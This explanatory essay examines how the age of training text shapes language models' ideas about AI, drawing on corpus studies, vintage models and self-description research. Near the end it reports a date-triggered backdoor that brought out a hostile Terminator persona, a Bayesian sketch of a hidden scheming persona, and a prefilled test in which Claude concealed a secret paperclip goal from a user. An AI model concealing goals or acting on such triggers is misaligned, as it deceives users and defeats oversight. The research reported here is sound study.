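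GPT-2's training data had a different bias because it consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least about three upvotes. Reddit opened in 2005, so an older page got in only if somebody still thought it worth sharing. GPT-3's developers then used this collection, among others, to train a filter to pick out good text.

There was no web before about 1990, so most older text in a training corpus comes from books, papers and scans. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) is an extreme case. Its corpus, which covers 1700 to 1913, is about 98% books, even though it also includes parliamentary debates, court records and scientific papers.

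A single book can contain as much text as hundreds of web pages. Elazar and colleagues found that the median document in C4 has 227 tokens. A 100,000-word novel has perhaps 130,000 tokens, as many as nearly 600 such documents. The longest document in The Pile, an encyclopedia of the social sciences, has 28 million tokens, as many as about 124,000 median C4 documents.

### How much of it is science fiction?

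No one appears to have published the share of science fiction in a large modern corpus. Counts exist for several smaller collections, but they differ.

| Collection | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (2014) | 7.5% | Science fiction among free, self-published e-books |
| BookCorpusOpen (2020) | 13.3% | The same, in a later and larger collection |
| All books listed on Smashwords (2021) | 7.8% | Science fiction among free and paid e-books |
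| A scrape of published 20th-century fiction (2019) | 45% | Speculative fiction, a broader category |

The first three rows come from *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021). BookCorpus helped train the early GPT models and Google's BERT. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) treats the use of such collections as evidence that engineers thought fiction could teach a model something about communication. Romance was the largest genre in BookCorpus, at 26%. Only 7,185 of its 11,038 books were distinct, and some had as many as five copies.

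All of these e-books come from Smashwords, a site for self-published authors that opened in 2008, so nearly all of this science fiction reached the web around the boundary between the two periods or later. A corpus can therefore contain a lot of science fiction but very little that is old.

Project Gutenberg, which puts out-of-copyright books online, has the opposite effect. According to *A standardized Project Gutenberg corpus for statistical analysis of natural language* (2018), science fiction was the site's largest bookshelf, with 1,341 books, ahead of children's series with 509. Another 83 items were on a shelf for *Astounding Stories*, a pulp magazine that began in 1930.

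The last row of the table is from *Fiction Sentence Expansion and Enhancement via Focused Objective and Novelty Curve Sampling* (2019), whose data came from an internet search for well-proofread fiction by published authors. The 45% depends on what that search happened to find, but it suggests that people who post published novels online particularly like speculative ones.

Even a high share of the books could be a small share of the corpus. If books supplied 5% of a corpus and science fiction 10% of the books, full novels in the genre would make up 0.5% of the whole, and many of them have no thinking machines in them. (The 5% and 10% are only for illustration.)

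But science fiction also reaches a model through plot summaries, fan wikis, reviews, quotations and subtitles, which could easily add up to more text than the novels themselves. If a famous robot novel of 130,000 tokens appears in the corpus once, and 5,000 web pages discuss it in 500 tokens each, the pages contain 2.5 million tokens, about 19 times as much as the novel. These numbers are invented too, but they are modest for a book that schools teach or that became a film. Most such pages would count as text from after 2010.

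### The books GPT-4 knew by heart

There is better evidence on which stories appear often enough for a model to memorise them. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested which books two OpenAI models had memorised. They drew 100 short passages, each containing exactly one name, from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. They then hid the name and asked the model to supply it. In one example, a person "dressed and hatted" comes in with a cup of tea, and the right answer is Gerty.

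The passage contains no clues to the name. Always answering "Mary" would be right 0.6% of the time, and one of the researchers attempted the task without looking anything up and got none right. A model that does well has almost certainly seen the text before, probably many times.

| Kind of book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Classics from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
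| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Pulitzer prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-4 recalled science fiction and fantasy about as well as public-domain classics, and more than four times as well as any other modern category. Of the 20 books still in copyright that it recalled best, 12 were science fiction or fantasy.

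This result is limited evidence about stories of thinking machines, because the best-known titles include *Harry Potter*, *The Fellowship of the Ring* and *The Hunger Games*, which have nothing to do with AI. GPT-4 supplied the right name 43% of the time for *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which has a depressed robot, 22% for *Neuromancer*, in which an AI schemes to escape its restrictions, and 17% for *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* Neither Clarke's *2001* nor any of Asimov's robot books is among the 50 highest-scoring books in copyright, though the sample may not have included them. The genre sample was also small, with 99 books across five groups of genres, so science fiction and fantasy may have had only about 20.

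GPT-4 tended to score higher on books whose text appeared more often in Google, Bing, C4 and The Pile. Chang and colleagues measured this by taking ten-word strings from each book and counting how often they turned up in each source. For books from before 1928, the rank correlation between these counts and GPT-4's score was between 0.70 and 0.84, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly. For later books it was between 0.21 and 0.41, which is weaker but still clearly more than chance.

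The copies were often fragments. The Internet Archive had the most matches for books in copyright, but readers' quotations on Goodreads, flashcards on Quizlet and study guides on LitCharts were also among the top ten sources. The researchers chose passages at random rather than picking famous ones, so much of each popular book must be online in pieces.

Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both the number of web copies and the memorisation, because a popular book has more copies everywhere, including in collections that no search engine covers. They don't claim that the web copies cause the memorisation. Which copies caused it hardly matters for estimating how much science fiction a model is trained on. High scores mean that the most popular titles are repeated far more than you would expect from a count of books.

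Memorised books also affected the models' answers about other books. When the models got a name wrong, they were much more likely to offer one from a book they had memorised than one from a book they hadn't. GPT-4's estimates of a random passage's publication date were off by an average of 0.6 years for the books it knew best and 14.5 years for those it knew least. It had evidently learned when famous novels came out, which could at least allow it to treat a story as a product of its time.

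These models date from 2023, so the exact scores are out of date. Later models probably still know popular texts better than obscure ones, since they also learn from web pages that quote popular books more often.

### A worked estimate

The share of AI text that comes from a period e depends on four quantities:

share of AI text from e = (dₑ × fₑ × lₑ × rₑ) / Σₖ (dₖ × fₖ × lₖ × rₖ)

Here d is the period's share of all distinct documents, f is the fraction of those documents that are about AI, l is the mean length in tokens of those AI documents, and r is how many times the model reads each one. The sum in the second half runs over all periods. The documents have to be distinct because otherwise the formula would count repeated pages twice.

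The inputs below are illustrative. The 5% for old documents is close to the share in C4 derived from Dodge and colleagues' figures, the 25% for recent documents is a little under the 29% derived from Pew's numbers, and the other inputs are guesses.

| | Before 2010 | 2010 to November 2022 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of documents (d) | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Fraction about AI (f) | 1% | 1% | 5% |
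| Mean length in tokens (l) | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Repetitions (r) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 2 | 14 | 12.5 |
| **Share of AI text** | **7%** | **49%** | **44%** |

On these inputs, text from before 2010 supplies 7% of what the model reads about AI. The next table changes one input for the old text at a time and leaves the others alone. (When the share of old documents changes, the middle period makes up the difference.)

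| Input for text from before 2010 | Low value | Old share of AI text | High value | Old share of AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of documents | 1% | 1.4% | 15% | 20% |
| Fraction about AI | 0.2% | 1.5% | 3% | 18% |
| Mean length | 500 | 1.9% | 10,000 | 27% |
| Repetitions | 1 | 3.6% | 10 | 27% |

Each of these values is possible. The share of old documents could be high because first-capture dates tend to be later than publication dates. Novels could raise the mean length, since replacing about 6% of a collection of 2,000-token documents with full-length novels brings the mean to 10,000 tokens. A page that stayed online through all 96 of FineWeb's archives could appear up to 96 times, far more than ten.

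Because the formula multiplies its inputs, errors in the same direction compound. Old text supplies 0.04% of the corpus's text about AI if all four inputs take their low values, and 95% if they all take their high values. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is too wide for the formula to settle the question until somebody measures the inputs.

The inputs for recent text also affect the result, though less. The old share would fall from 7% to 4.9% if 10% of recent documents were about AI rather than 5%, and would rise to 9.5% if only 2% were.

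The estimate depends heavily on what counts as "about AI." *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Pew Research Center, 2025) covers a month of browsing by 900 American adults. Its broadest measure included any page that mentioned AI even once. A narrower one included only pages where AI was prominent, and visits to in-depth content about AI were relatively rare. The broad definition would inflate the recent period most, because shops and banks now mention AI on pages about other things. The 9.30% of documents that Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged can't stand in for f, because it includes an unknown number flagged by mistake and isn't divided by period.

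For AI discourse in a large training corpus, nobody appears to have published any of the following:

- the fraction of each period's documents that are about AI
- the mean length of those documents, by period
- how often a model reads each one, by writing date rather than crawl date
- how much text comes from the early futurist forums, such as the Extropians list and SL4
- how much is science fiction, with summaries, fan wikis and reviews counted alongside the novels

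Researchers could measure all of these in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's. For the models most people use, only the companies that trained them could do this.

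## What does a model believe about machines if it learns only from older text?

Nobody has measured how much of a model's training text about AI comes from each period, but researchers can test the effect of old text more directly by training a model on nothing else and then asking it about machines. Owain Evans calls a model whose training text stops at a chosen year a "vintage model".

Developers have trained dozens of models only on older text, mostly out of historical interest or to test trading strategies on a model whose training text contains no data on how the market later moved. Of the published tests, only one seems to touch on AI, and it is a single unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

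### A chatbot from 1930

The best-known vintage model is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe it as the largest vintage model they know of. It learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose that cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

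They also trained a second model on the web corpus FineWeb, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models did about equally well on language and numeracy, but the FineWeb model did better on knowledge questions. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

The talkie-lm page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers the twin for controlled comparisons, but differences in the two models' answers about machines could come from more than the age of their training text. Talkie trained on books and patents transcribed from scanned paper, while its twin trained on web pages. In a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the transcription software produced strings like "l^^ely e^merald ^reen". Models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning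 raised this to 70%. If Talkie had vaguer ideas about machines than its twin, transcription errors could be part of the reason.

### How later text gets in

A vintage model is useful only if its corpus really stops where it should. Temporal leakage, in which later information slips in, can happen in at least four ways:

- A modern document has an old date by mistake.
- An old book comes with a later introduction or later footnotes.
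- The software that transcribes a scan adds modern facts. Levine and colleagues found that newer transcription systems, which use AI models, are prone to this.
- A modern model helps with the post-training.

To catch the first two, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for anachronistic sequences of words and removes whole documents, but it missed some. An earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

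This is a problem for anyone interested in machines, because the first newspaper stories about electronic brains appeared in the same postwar years. Even a very small amount of leaked text might be enough to affect what a model believes about machines. If one token in a million came from after 1930, Talkie's corpus would contain 260,000 such tokens, or about 500 documents of 500 tokens each. Three hundred paraphrases taught GPT-3 some of the habits of an invented chatbot, although they weren't mixed into nearly as much other text.

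Post-training is harder to keep free of modern influence, because there were no chatbot conversations in 1930 to learn from. Levine and colleagues began with material that was easy to turn into requests and replies, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged Talkie's replies during a round of reinforcement learning, and the average rating it gave rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After that, the researchers trained Talkie on conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this inevitably makes Talkie's behavior anachronistic, and report that the 7-billion-parameter version came out of reinforcement learning "speaking in listicles".

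The chat version of Talkie learned its facts from text written before 1931, but some of its conversational behavior comes from 2026. That behavior could matter more than the facts for questions about what an assistant is like. The base model is therefore better to test, though harder to question. Other projects have the same problem. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Mr. Chatterbox, a similar model, also relied on modern models to write its practice conversations.

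Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, took a stricter approach with a series of more recent models. They had a modern model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turn dated web pages into questions and answers using only content from the page and a fixed list of connecting words, such as pronouns and conjunctions. A script rejected every pair that broke this rule. This keeps out later facts and vocabulary, but the choice of questions can still reflect what a modern model treats as worth asking.

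### Computers who work from ten to six

Levine and colleagues tested whether Talkie could learn to program and how surprising later history was to it, but they report no tests of what it believes about thinking machines, and the only evidence on that question is anecdotal.

In 1930 a computer was a person who did calculations. In a thread titled *Talkie* on the forum Hacker News, a user asked the Talkie model about the future of computers. Its answer was that they might find steady work in offices, with comfortable pay and hours probably from ten to six. Its answer to a question about digital computers was that these were the ones who calculate with their fingers.

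The answer is funny but sensible, and it shows how easily a test of such a model could go wrong. A question about "AI" or "computers" wouldn't measure Talkie's beliefs about thinking machines, because it uses those words differently. The questions would have to describe the machine or use period terms such as "automaton" and "mechanical man".

Talkie may well have read about such things. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) argues that machines could evolve minds, and the play *R.U.R.* was first staged in 1921. According to Scientific American's *Where Are the Talking Robots?*, the play features a robot named Sulla who speaks four languages so well that a visitor refuses to believe she isn't human. A corpus that ends in 1930 therefore already contains stories about rebellious robots, but no accounts of real computers to compare them with.

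A model trained only on text up to 1930 can give answers that reflect an earlier period. The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that one such model, Talkie, described a 2026 in which Europe has a billion inhabitants, railways cross the continent, and steamships link London and New York in ten days. Fast liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about five days by 1930, half the time Talkie predicted for 2026. The Decoder compares Talkie's description to a Victorian futurist novel. A date limit sets the latest year a model can know about, but most of the text can be decades older, and the answers may reflect that older text.

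Talkie also doesn't usually describe itself as a machine. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, Breen asked the chat version "Who are you?" with no further instructions, and it normally answered with a historical person or a profession. His main interest was in adjusting single neurons inside the model, which produced an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and "Rebellion personified". He used one main prompt and a compressed copy of the model, and presents the results as leads to follow up. Still, Talkie answered as a person even after a good deal of training on chat, some of it with Claude, so the chat format alone evidently doesn't teach a model that it is an AI.

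Anyone could now do these tests properly. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) lists five other historical chatbots and base models, and describes training a model with a text cutoff of 1900 for about $80. That model has only 340 million parameters, probably too few for its opinions to be consistent enough to study.

### A model for every year since 1999

Models trained only on text up to 1930 can't show how the futurist writing of the 1990s and 2000s affects what a model believes about machines. The useful models for that question come from finance, where researchers want to know whether a model can predict share prices or whether its training text already included what happened.

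*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series of models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. Each model is the previous year's model trained on one more year of text. For eleven of them, the training text ends before 2010, so it may include Vinge's 1993 talk and some of the early mailing lists, but it contains nothing about modern neural networks.

In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) turned the series into chatbots and checked them for leakage by asking each one to complete sentences about presidents and major events. No model named a president or event from after its cutoff date, and the models were right 76 times out of 80 on events from before it.

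One of the sentences began "In 2022, a major milestone", and the correct ending was "ChatGPT". This sentence was there only to help He and colleagues detect leaks, but it is the closest thing to a published test of how a model's beliefs about AI change with the age of its training text.

| Text up to | How the model ended the sentence |
|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | "Chatbot" or "The Chatbot" |
| 2002 | "AI-1" |
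| 2003–2009 | "Chatbot" |
| 2010–2012 | "The Language Model" |
| 2013–2014 | "The Turing Test" |
| 2015 | "AI Language Model" |
| 2016–2019 | "The Chatbot" |
| 2020 | "AI Language Model" |
| 2021–2022 | "AI Assistant" |
| 2023–2024 | "ChatGPT" |

This table is not a reliable history of AI. The 2013 model already answered "The Turing Test", so that answer didn't originate in the 2014 newspaper reports that a chatbot had passed the test. Neighbouring models share most of their training, so seven identical answers in a row are not seven independent pieces of evidence. The sentence given to the models evidently hinted at a program that talks, because the 1999 model probably wouldn't have answered "Chatbot" otherwise. None of the models named HAL or Skynet, but a sentence in the style of a news summary is unlikely to prompt the names of fictional machines.

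Post-training also makes the models harder to compare. Every model in the series learned to chat from the same 425,000 examples. GPT-4.1 selected them because they needed no knowledge from after 1999, but GPT-3 wrote about 67,000 of them. The 1999 model therefore has some of the habits of a 2020 chatbot. He and colleagues suspect that the shared examples made the models from different years less distinct.

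The models are also weak. When an automatic judge compared their answers with those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model trained on about 31 times as much text, the 1999 model won 12.6% of the time and the 2024 model 16.8%. This weakness need not be permanent. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a newer series with up to 4 billion parameters, whose 2024 version nearly matches Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on two tests of common sense.

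### Why a limit of 2013 still lets in 1995

The DatedGPT series has twelve models, with yearly training data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, so unlike the ChronoGPT models, none starts from the weights of an earlier one. Their average scores on general tests range only from 39.4 to 41.8, so any difference in their beliefs about AI would be hard to attribute to ability.

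The limits are crawl dates, so they exclude later text but, as Yan and colleagues point out, not pages from the 1990s. That suits their purpose, but it restricts what the series could show about old text. The 2013 model was trained on text still online by then, which could include science fiction and futurist essays. Comparing it with the 2024 model would show the effect of a decade of newer text. It wouldn't show the effect of text from before 2010 alone, since both models may have been trained on plenty of it.

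Another limitation is that the training text comes from FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational. It probably contains few robot stories or mailing-list arguments.

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, come closer to separating the periods. They divided 100 billion tokens of the same corpus into six two-year slices by crawl date and trained a small model, or expert, on each. To answer a question about a given year, the system switches off every expert whose slice is later and combines the predictions of the rest:

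P(next token | text) = Σₖ wₖ(text) × Pₖ(next token | text)

Here Pₖ is the prediction of expert k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. In the simplest version, all the weights are equal, so the prediction for a question about 2018 is the average of three experts' predictions. In another version, a small network learns to set the weights based on the text.

This is the same sum that describes how an ideal predictor would mix the periods it has read, but here the parts are separate and anyone can inspect them. If the network gave a high weight to the 2013–2014 expert whenever the text concerned a computer facing shutdown, that would be direct evidence that the system relies on that slice for the subject. Nobody seems to have checked whether it does. The slices overlap in writing date and differ a lot in size, from 8.7 billion tokens for 2013–2014 to 24.8 billion for 2017–2018.

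The best combination of experts, each trained on part of the text, scored 5.6% lower on general tests than a single model trained on all of it. On questions whose answers change over time, the combination beat ordinary models of comparable size by about 3%.

Studying the period just before ChatGPT doesn't require training a new model, because every model from before November 2022 learned only from text written before then. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* gives September 2020 as the training cutoff of GPT-J and the Pythia models, which were trained on a public corpus and are still available. He and colleagues gave their 2022 sentence to two versions of GPT-2 from 2019. The smaller one produced "The AI Bot" and the larger one "Alexa".

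### Models that have read every period

Most models people use have read text of all ages. The question for them is which period's answer they give when the periods disagree.

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked models these questions without mentioning a date. Llama 2's answers best matched those for 2019, although its training text ran to September 2022. The researchers guessed that recent facts appear less often in the training text, which makes sense if people keep writing about a year long after it ends.

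They then trained Llama 2 on about 5,000 questions with the answers for a single year, still without mentioning the year. On new questions, training on 2022 answers improved its score for 2022 by up to 62%, and training on 2010 answers multiplied its score for 2010 by 2.8. They had chosen questions that the model could already answer correctly in at least some of ten attempts, so the training mostly changed which known facts the model gave as answers, rather than teaching it new ones.

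Llama 2 is an old model now, but the finding is clearly relevant to what models believe about AI. The correct answer to "What can a computer do?" has changed many times since 1950, and a model has presumably read most of the versions. If beliefs about AI follow the same pattern, a model's default answer would lag a few years behind its newest text, and a modest amount of training could shift it to an earlier or later year. The comparison is inexact because a table has one right entry for each year, whereas people in any year disagree about what machines are like.

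### What year is it?

Newer work suggests that a model can encode two different current dates at once. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* compares the year models give with the year implied by the verb tenses they use after a date. The table covers the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, whose training text ran to 2023.

| Situation | Year it states | Year its verbs imply |
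|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 2015 | 2021 |
| After midtraining | 2011 | 2023 |
| After post-training | 2023 | About 2023 |
| Told that it is 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| Told that it is 2058 | 2058 | 2030 |

For the last two rows, the researchers used a version they had trained to expect a date in its instructions.

A base model has no settled idea of the current year. Its stated year is an average over ten prompts such as "Write a story about the current year", and after midtraining the individual answers were scattered widely around 2011. In its pretraining and midtraining text, the years that most often followed the word "In" were 2008 and 2010. A base model that starts a story about "today" may therefore set it more than a decade before its text ends, and if the story has a computer in it, the computer might be of the same age. (That last step is a guess.)

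Post-training determines the year a model states, but not necessarily the year its verbs imply. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the post-training examples, the model gave the current year as 2223, but its verbs still implied 2022. When they instead told the model the date, for 351 different target years, it stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Larger and newer models showed a similar gap. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, stated the right year every time, and its verbs matched for 53% of the years.

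Beliefs about AI could divide in the same way. Developers train an assistant to describe itself accurately and can tell it that the year is 2026, but it may still make older assumptions about machines in stories, plans and offhand remarks, where nobody has asked it to describe itself. The parallel may not hold, though, because verb tense appears in nearly every sentence a model reads, and few beliefs about AI are so pervasive. When the researchers tried to recover the current year from factual knowledge instead of grammar, the results were unclear, so a model's facts may not belong to any one year. Midtraining also shifted the model's verb use by about two years, which suggests that adding recent text late in training can change more than a model's explicit statements.

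### An outdated picture of AI

Even a model that has the correct date has an outdated picture of AI, because its training text was complete before anyone could write about that model. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives GPT-5's reported knowledge cutoff as September 2024. Unless it searches the web, GPT-5 has no information about the two years of AI progress since then, including its own release.

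A model trained only on older text sometimes makes up answers about newer technology. The 2024 version of DatedGPT did this when asked "What is Claude Code?", a programming tool that Anthropic released in February 2025. Newer text doesn't always prevent odd answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on text up to the end of 2023, which surely covered ChatGPT, yet it completed a sentence about 2022 from He and colleagues with "LLaMA", the name of its own model family. That is one answer from one small model, and its post-training may be the cause.

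*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* compares models' knowledge with their claims about it, using 2,226 facts, and includes ChronoGPT-Instruct and DatedGPT. The same design would work for facts about AI. No published study seems to have asked a range of models what AI can currently do and then identified the period their answers describe. Such a study would take few resources and would quickly show whether the models describe the machines of 2024 or 2010.

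### Bird names and Terminators

In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model's sense of time was surprisingly easy to change, although the experiments on the current year make it seem hard to change. After learning only some 19th-century names for birds, their chatbot cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

The two results may not conflict. Adding 200 to every year changes the dates but leaves the rest of the language modern. Only writers of a certain time would use an archaic bird name, so the name is also associated with their other beliefs. The studies also measured different things, since a model can praise the telegraph without changing how it treats verbs after a date. If this explanation is right, old vocabulary in a prompt or a training set should bring out old beliefs about machines more than a statement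 that the year is 1995 would.

The bird-name experiment can't test this, because people wrote very little about AI in the 19th century. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer. Researchers trained a model on the goals of the Terminator in the second film, who protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's killer Terminator, the opposite of those it was trained on.

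Nothing in that training described the killer's goals. The model must have learned them from what it had read about a 1984 film, and a date was enough to trigger them. This is the clearest case so far of a model's behavior being shaped by old fiction about a machine. But the researchers had first trained the model to play that character, so it doesn't follow that an ordinary assistant would turn hostile when given the date. A fairer test would be to give the model harmless 1990s vocabulary unrelated to AI, such as the names of modems and discontinued soft drinks, and then ask it what it would do if someone tried to switch it off.

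## What do models say they are, and where do those descriptions come from?

Ordinary assistants don't always describe themselves consistently. A chatbot may deny being conscious when a user asks directly, but write about jogging through a park when asked for a diary entry. The two descriptions can come from different parts of its training, only some of which are web text.

*Who Put the I in AI?*, by Kristina Šekrst of the University of Zagreb, traces such statements from the training text to the finished chatbot. It compares two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a corpus assembled before chatbot transcripts were common, while OLMo 2 was trained on a newer corpus that includes them. The developers of both saved copies of the models during training, called checkpoints, so Šekrst could give the same test items to 34 checkpoints of one Pythia model and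 32 of one OLMo 2 model. There were 40 items, some of them only for models that can chat.

She also tested OLMo 2 after each of three post-training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. The third stage, which produces the released version, is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Altogether, the models wrote about 90,000 continuations.

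### Counting "as an AI language model"

Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to pick up the habit of denying feelings from the web, where people have posted so many conversations with chatbots that do this. The prediction failed, and her phrase counts help to explain why. They show how often each phrase occurs per billion tokens. (Dolma v1.7 stands in for OLMo 2's corpus, which is similar but not identical.)

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Fine-tuning conversations | Preference pairs |
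|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase appears about 730 times in Dolma, even at a rate of 0.28 per billion, because Dolma is so large. It appears about 1,700 times in the fine-tuning conversations, a collection roughly 4,000 times smaller. Šekrst had to estimate the size of that collection from its character count, but a 10% error would hardly matter because the rates differ by a factor of nearly 10,000.

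One test item gave the models the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. OLMo 2's base model gave "access" 96% and "feelings" 0.1%, as you would expect from ordinary English, since people often say they don't have access to something but seldom say they don't have feelings. The probability of "feelings" stayed between 0.06% and 2% from one billion to four trillion tokens of pretraining. Fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens then raised it to 25%, with "access" at 24% and "opinions" at 30%.

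### From narrator to speaker

The newer corpus may still have taught OLMo 2 something about chatbots. Šekrst asked the models about ten traits, such as being in pain or afraid of shutdown, and framed each question in five ways. One framing was a plain question, and another was the start of a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question.

Pythia wrote in the first person as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst, who read all 62, judged them to be accidents. OLMo 2's base model did so in 765 of 40,000, about 13 times as often. But 74% of those were in the story framing, where the model could be writing a chatbot character's lines. After a plain question, the rate was only 0.8%.

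This is the study's best candidate for an effect of the text's age, since one corpus is newer than the other. However, the comparison is confounded because the models also differ in size and in the amount of training text. Counts of related phrases offer only mild support. Expressions like "the chatbot said" occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma, but Dolma is nearly seven times as large, so the rate per billion tokens is only about 50% higher.

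Supervised fine-tuning made a much bigger difference. It raised the share of continuations in which OLMo 2 wrote as an AI from 1.8% to 31.1%, and the share hardly changed after that. Preference optimisation mainly affected which claims the model made about itself. After a plain question, the share of replies that claimed the trait fell from 25.2% to 12.4%.

### A diary with birdsong in it

The released chatbot still had no single account of itself. Šekrst sampled 25 replies to each of several requests.

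| Request | Replies, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 23 denied it, 2 claimed it |
| The same, in one word and without hedging | 15 denied it, 9 claimed it |
| The same, ignoring its guidelines | 6 denied it, 19 claimed it |
| A diary entry as itself | 24 described a human day |
| A diary entry as a fictional AI | 12 had AI-style content |

When asked to write a diary as itself, the model described waking to birdsong, walking by a river and feeling a slight heaviness in the head. People wrote nearly all the diaries in its training data, so a request for a diary leads it to draw mostly on their text. The model could also write as an AI, but did so only about half the time when the request called for it.

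The strongest influence was the chat template, a fixed format that developers use to mark whose turn it is to speak and that users never see. When Šekrst removed the template and gave the released model plain text, the share of continuations in which it wrote as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Without the template, the model claimed the trait after a plain question 32.4% of the time, up from 8.0% with it and close to the base model's 30%. Post-training had evidently tied the new self-description to the chat format and left much of the older behavior in place.

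These models are small, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the assistants most people use. A program also sorted the replies by searching the first 300 characters for expressions such as "no" and "I feel". That is good enough for comparing stages, but the exact percentages shouldn't be relied on much. A 2026 study cited by Šekrst offers some support from a wider range of models. Hubert Plisiecki and colleagues gave a 48-item questionnaire to 206 open models and also found that post-training installs a persona and suppresses some of its first-person claims.

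### Choosing from a cast

The persona selection model, the theory that pretraining supplies a cast of characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, fits these results well. Marks and colleagues suggest asking, about any training example, what sort of character would give this reply to this prompt. Training on the example then makes the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the idea is an application of Bayes' rule:

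P(character | prompt and reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character and prompt)

The first term on the right comes from pretraining, so old stories about machines could affect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives a 5% chance that the AI in a conversation is secretly scheming and a 95% chance that it is honest. Post-training then rewards a helpful answer about tax returns. A schemer in a novel would give the same answer, because it behaves well until late in the story, so the 5% doesn't change. Now suppose the rewarded reply admits to a mistake nobody had noticed, which an honest AI would do 80% of the time and a schemer 20%. The chance of a schemer falls to 0.01 / 0.77, or 1.3%. On this view, a lot of post-training on polite answers could barely change the probability of a character learned from old stories.

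Some of the evidence comes from inside the models, where researchers can identify patterns of activity, called features, that respond to particular subjects. Marks and colleagues report that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and for computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active when an assistant talks to a user. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Text about people such as consultants and librarians may therefore shape an assistant as much as text about robots does.

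The strict version of the theory is probably too simple. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model likes and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. It wrote "heads", which led to the pleasant task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs, the model before post-training typically favored neither side. Post-training had changed the model's predictions even when the Assistant wasn't speaking. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their theory explains.

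### Paperclips and ancestors

Two of their examples show how hard it is to tell which period a model's self-description comes from. In the first, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of its private reasoning, as a warning to itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned about how to avoid the subject, and then gave the user a friendly, ordinary answer.

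Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded the goal of making paperclips, so the paperclip maker must have come from text. That text is almost certainly no older than 2003, the date of the earliest known example. It could be much newer, because people still retell the story, and most of the pages the model learned it from may date from 2010 or later.

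The completion is also very little evidence of what Claude wants, because the researchers had already written that there was a secret goal and the model only had to name a plausible one. More interestingly, they remark, without giving figures, that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips.

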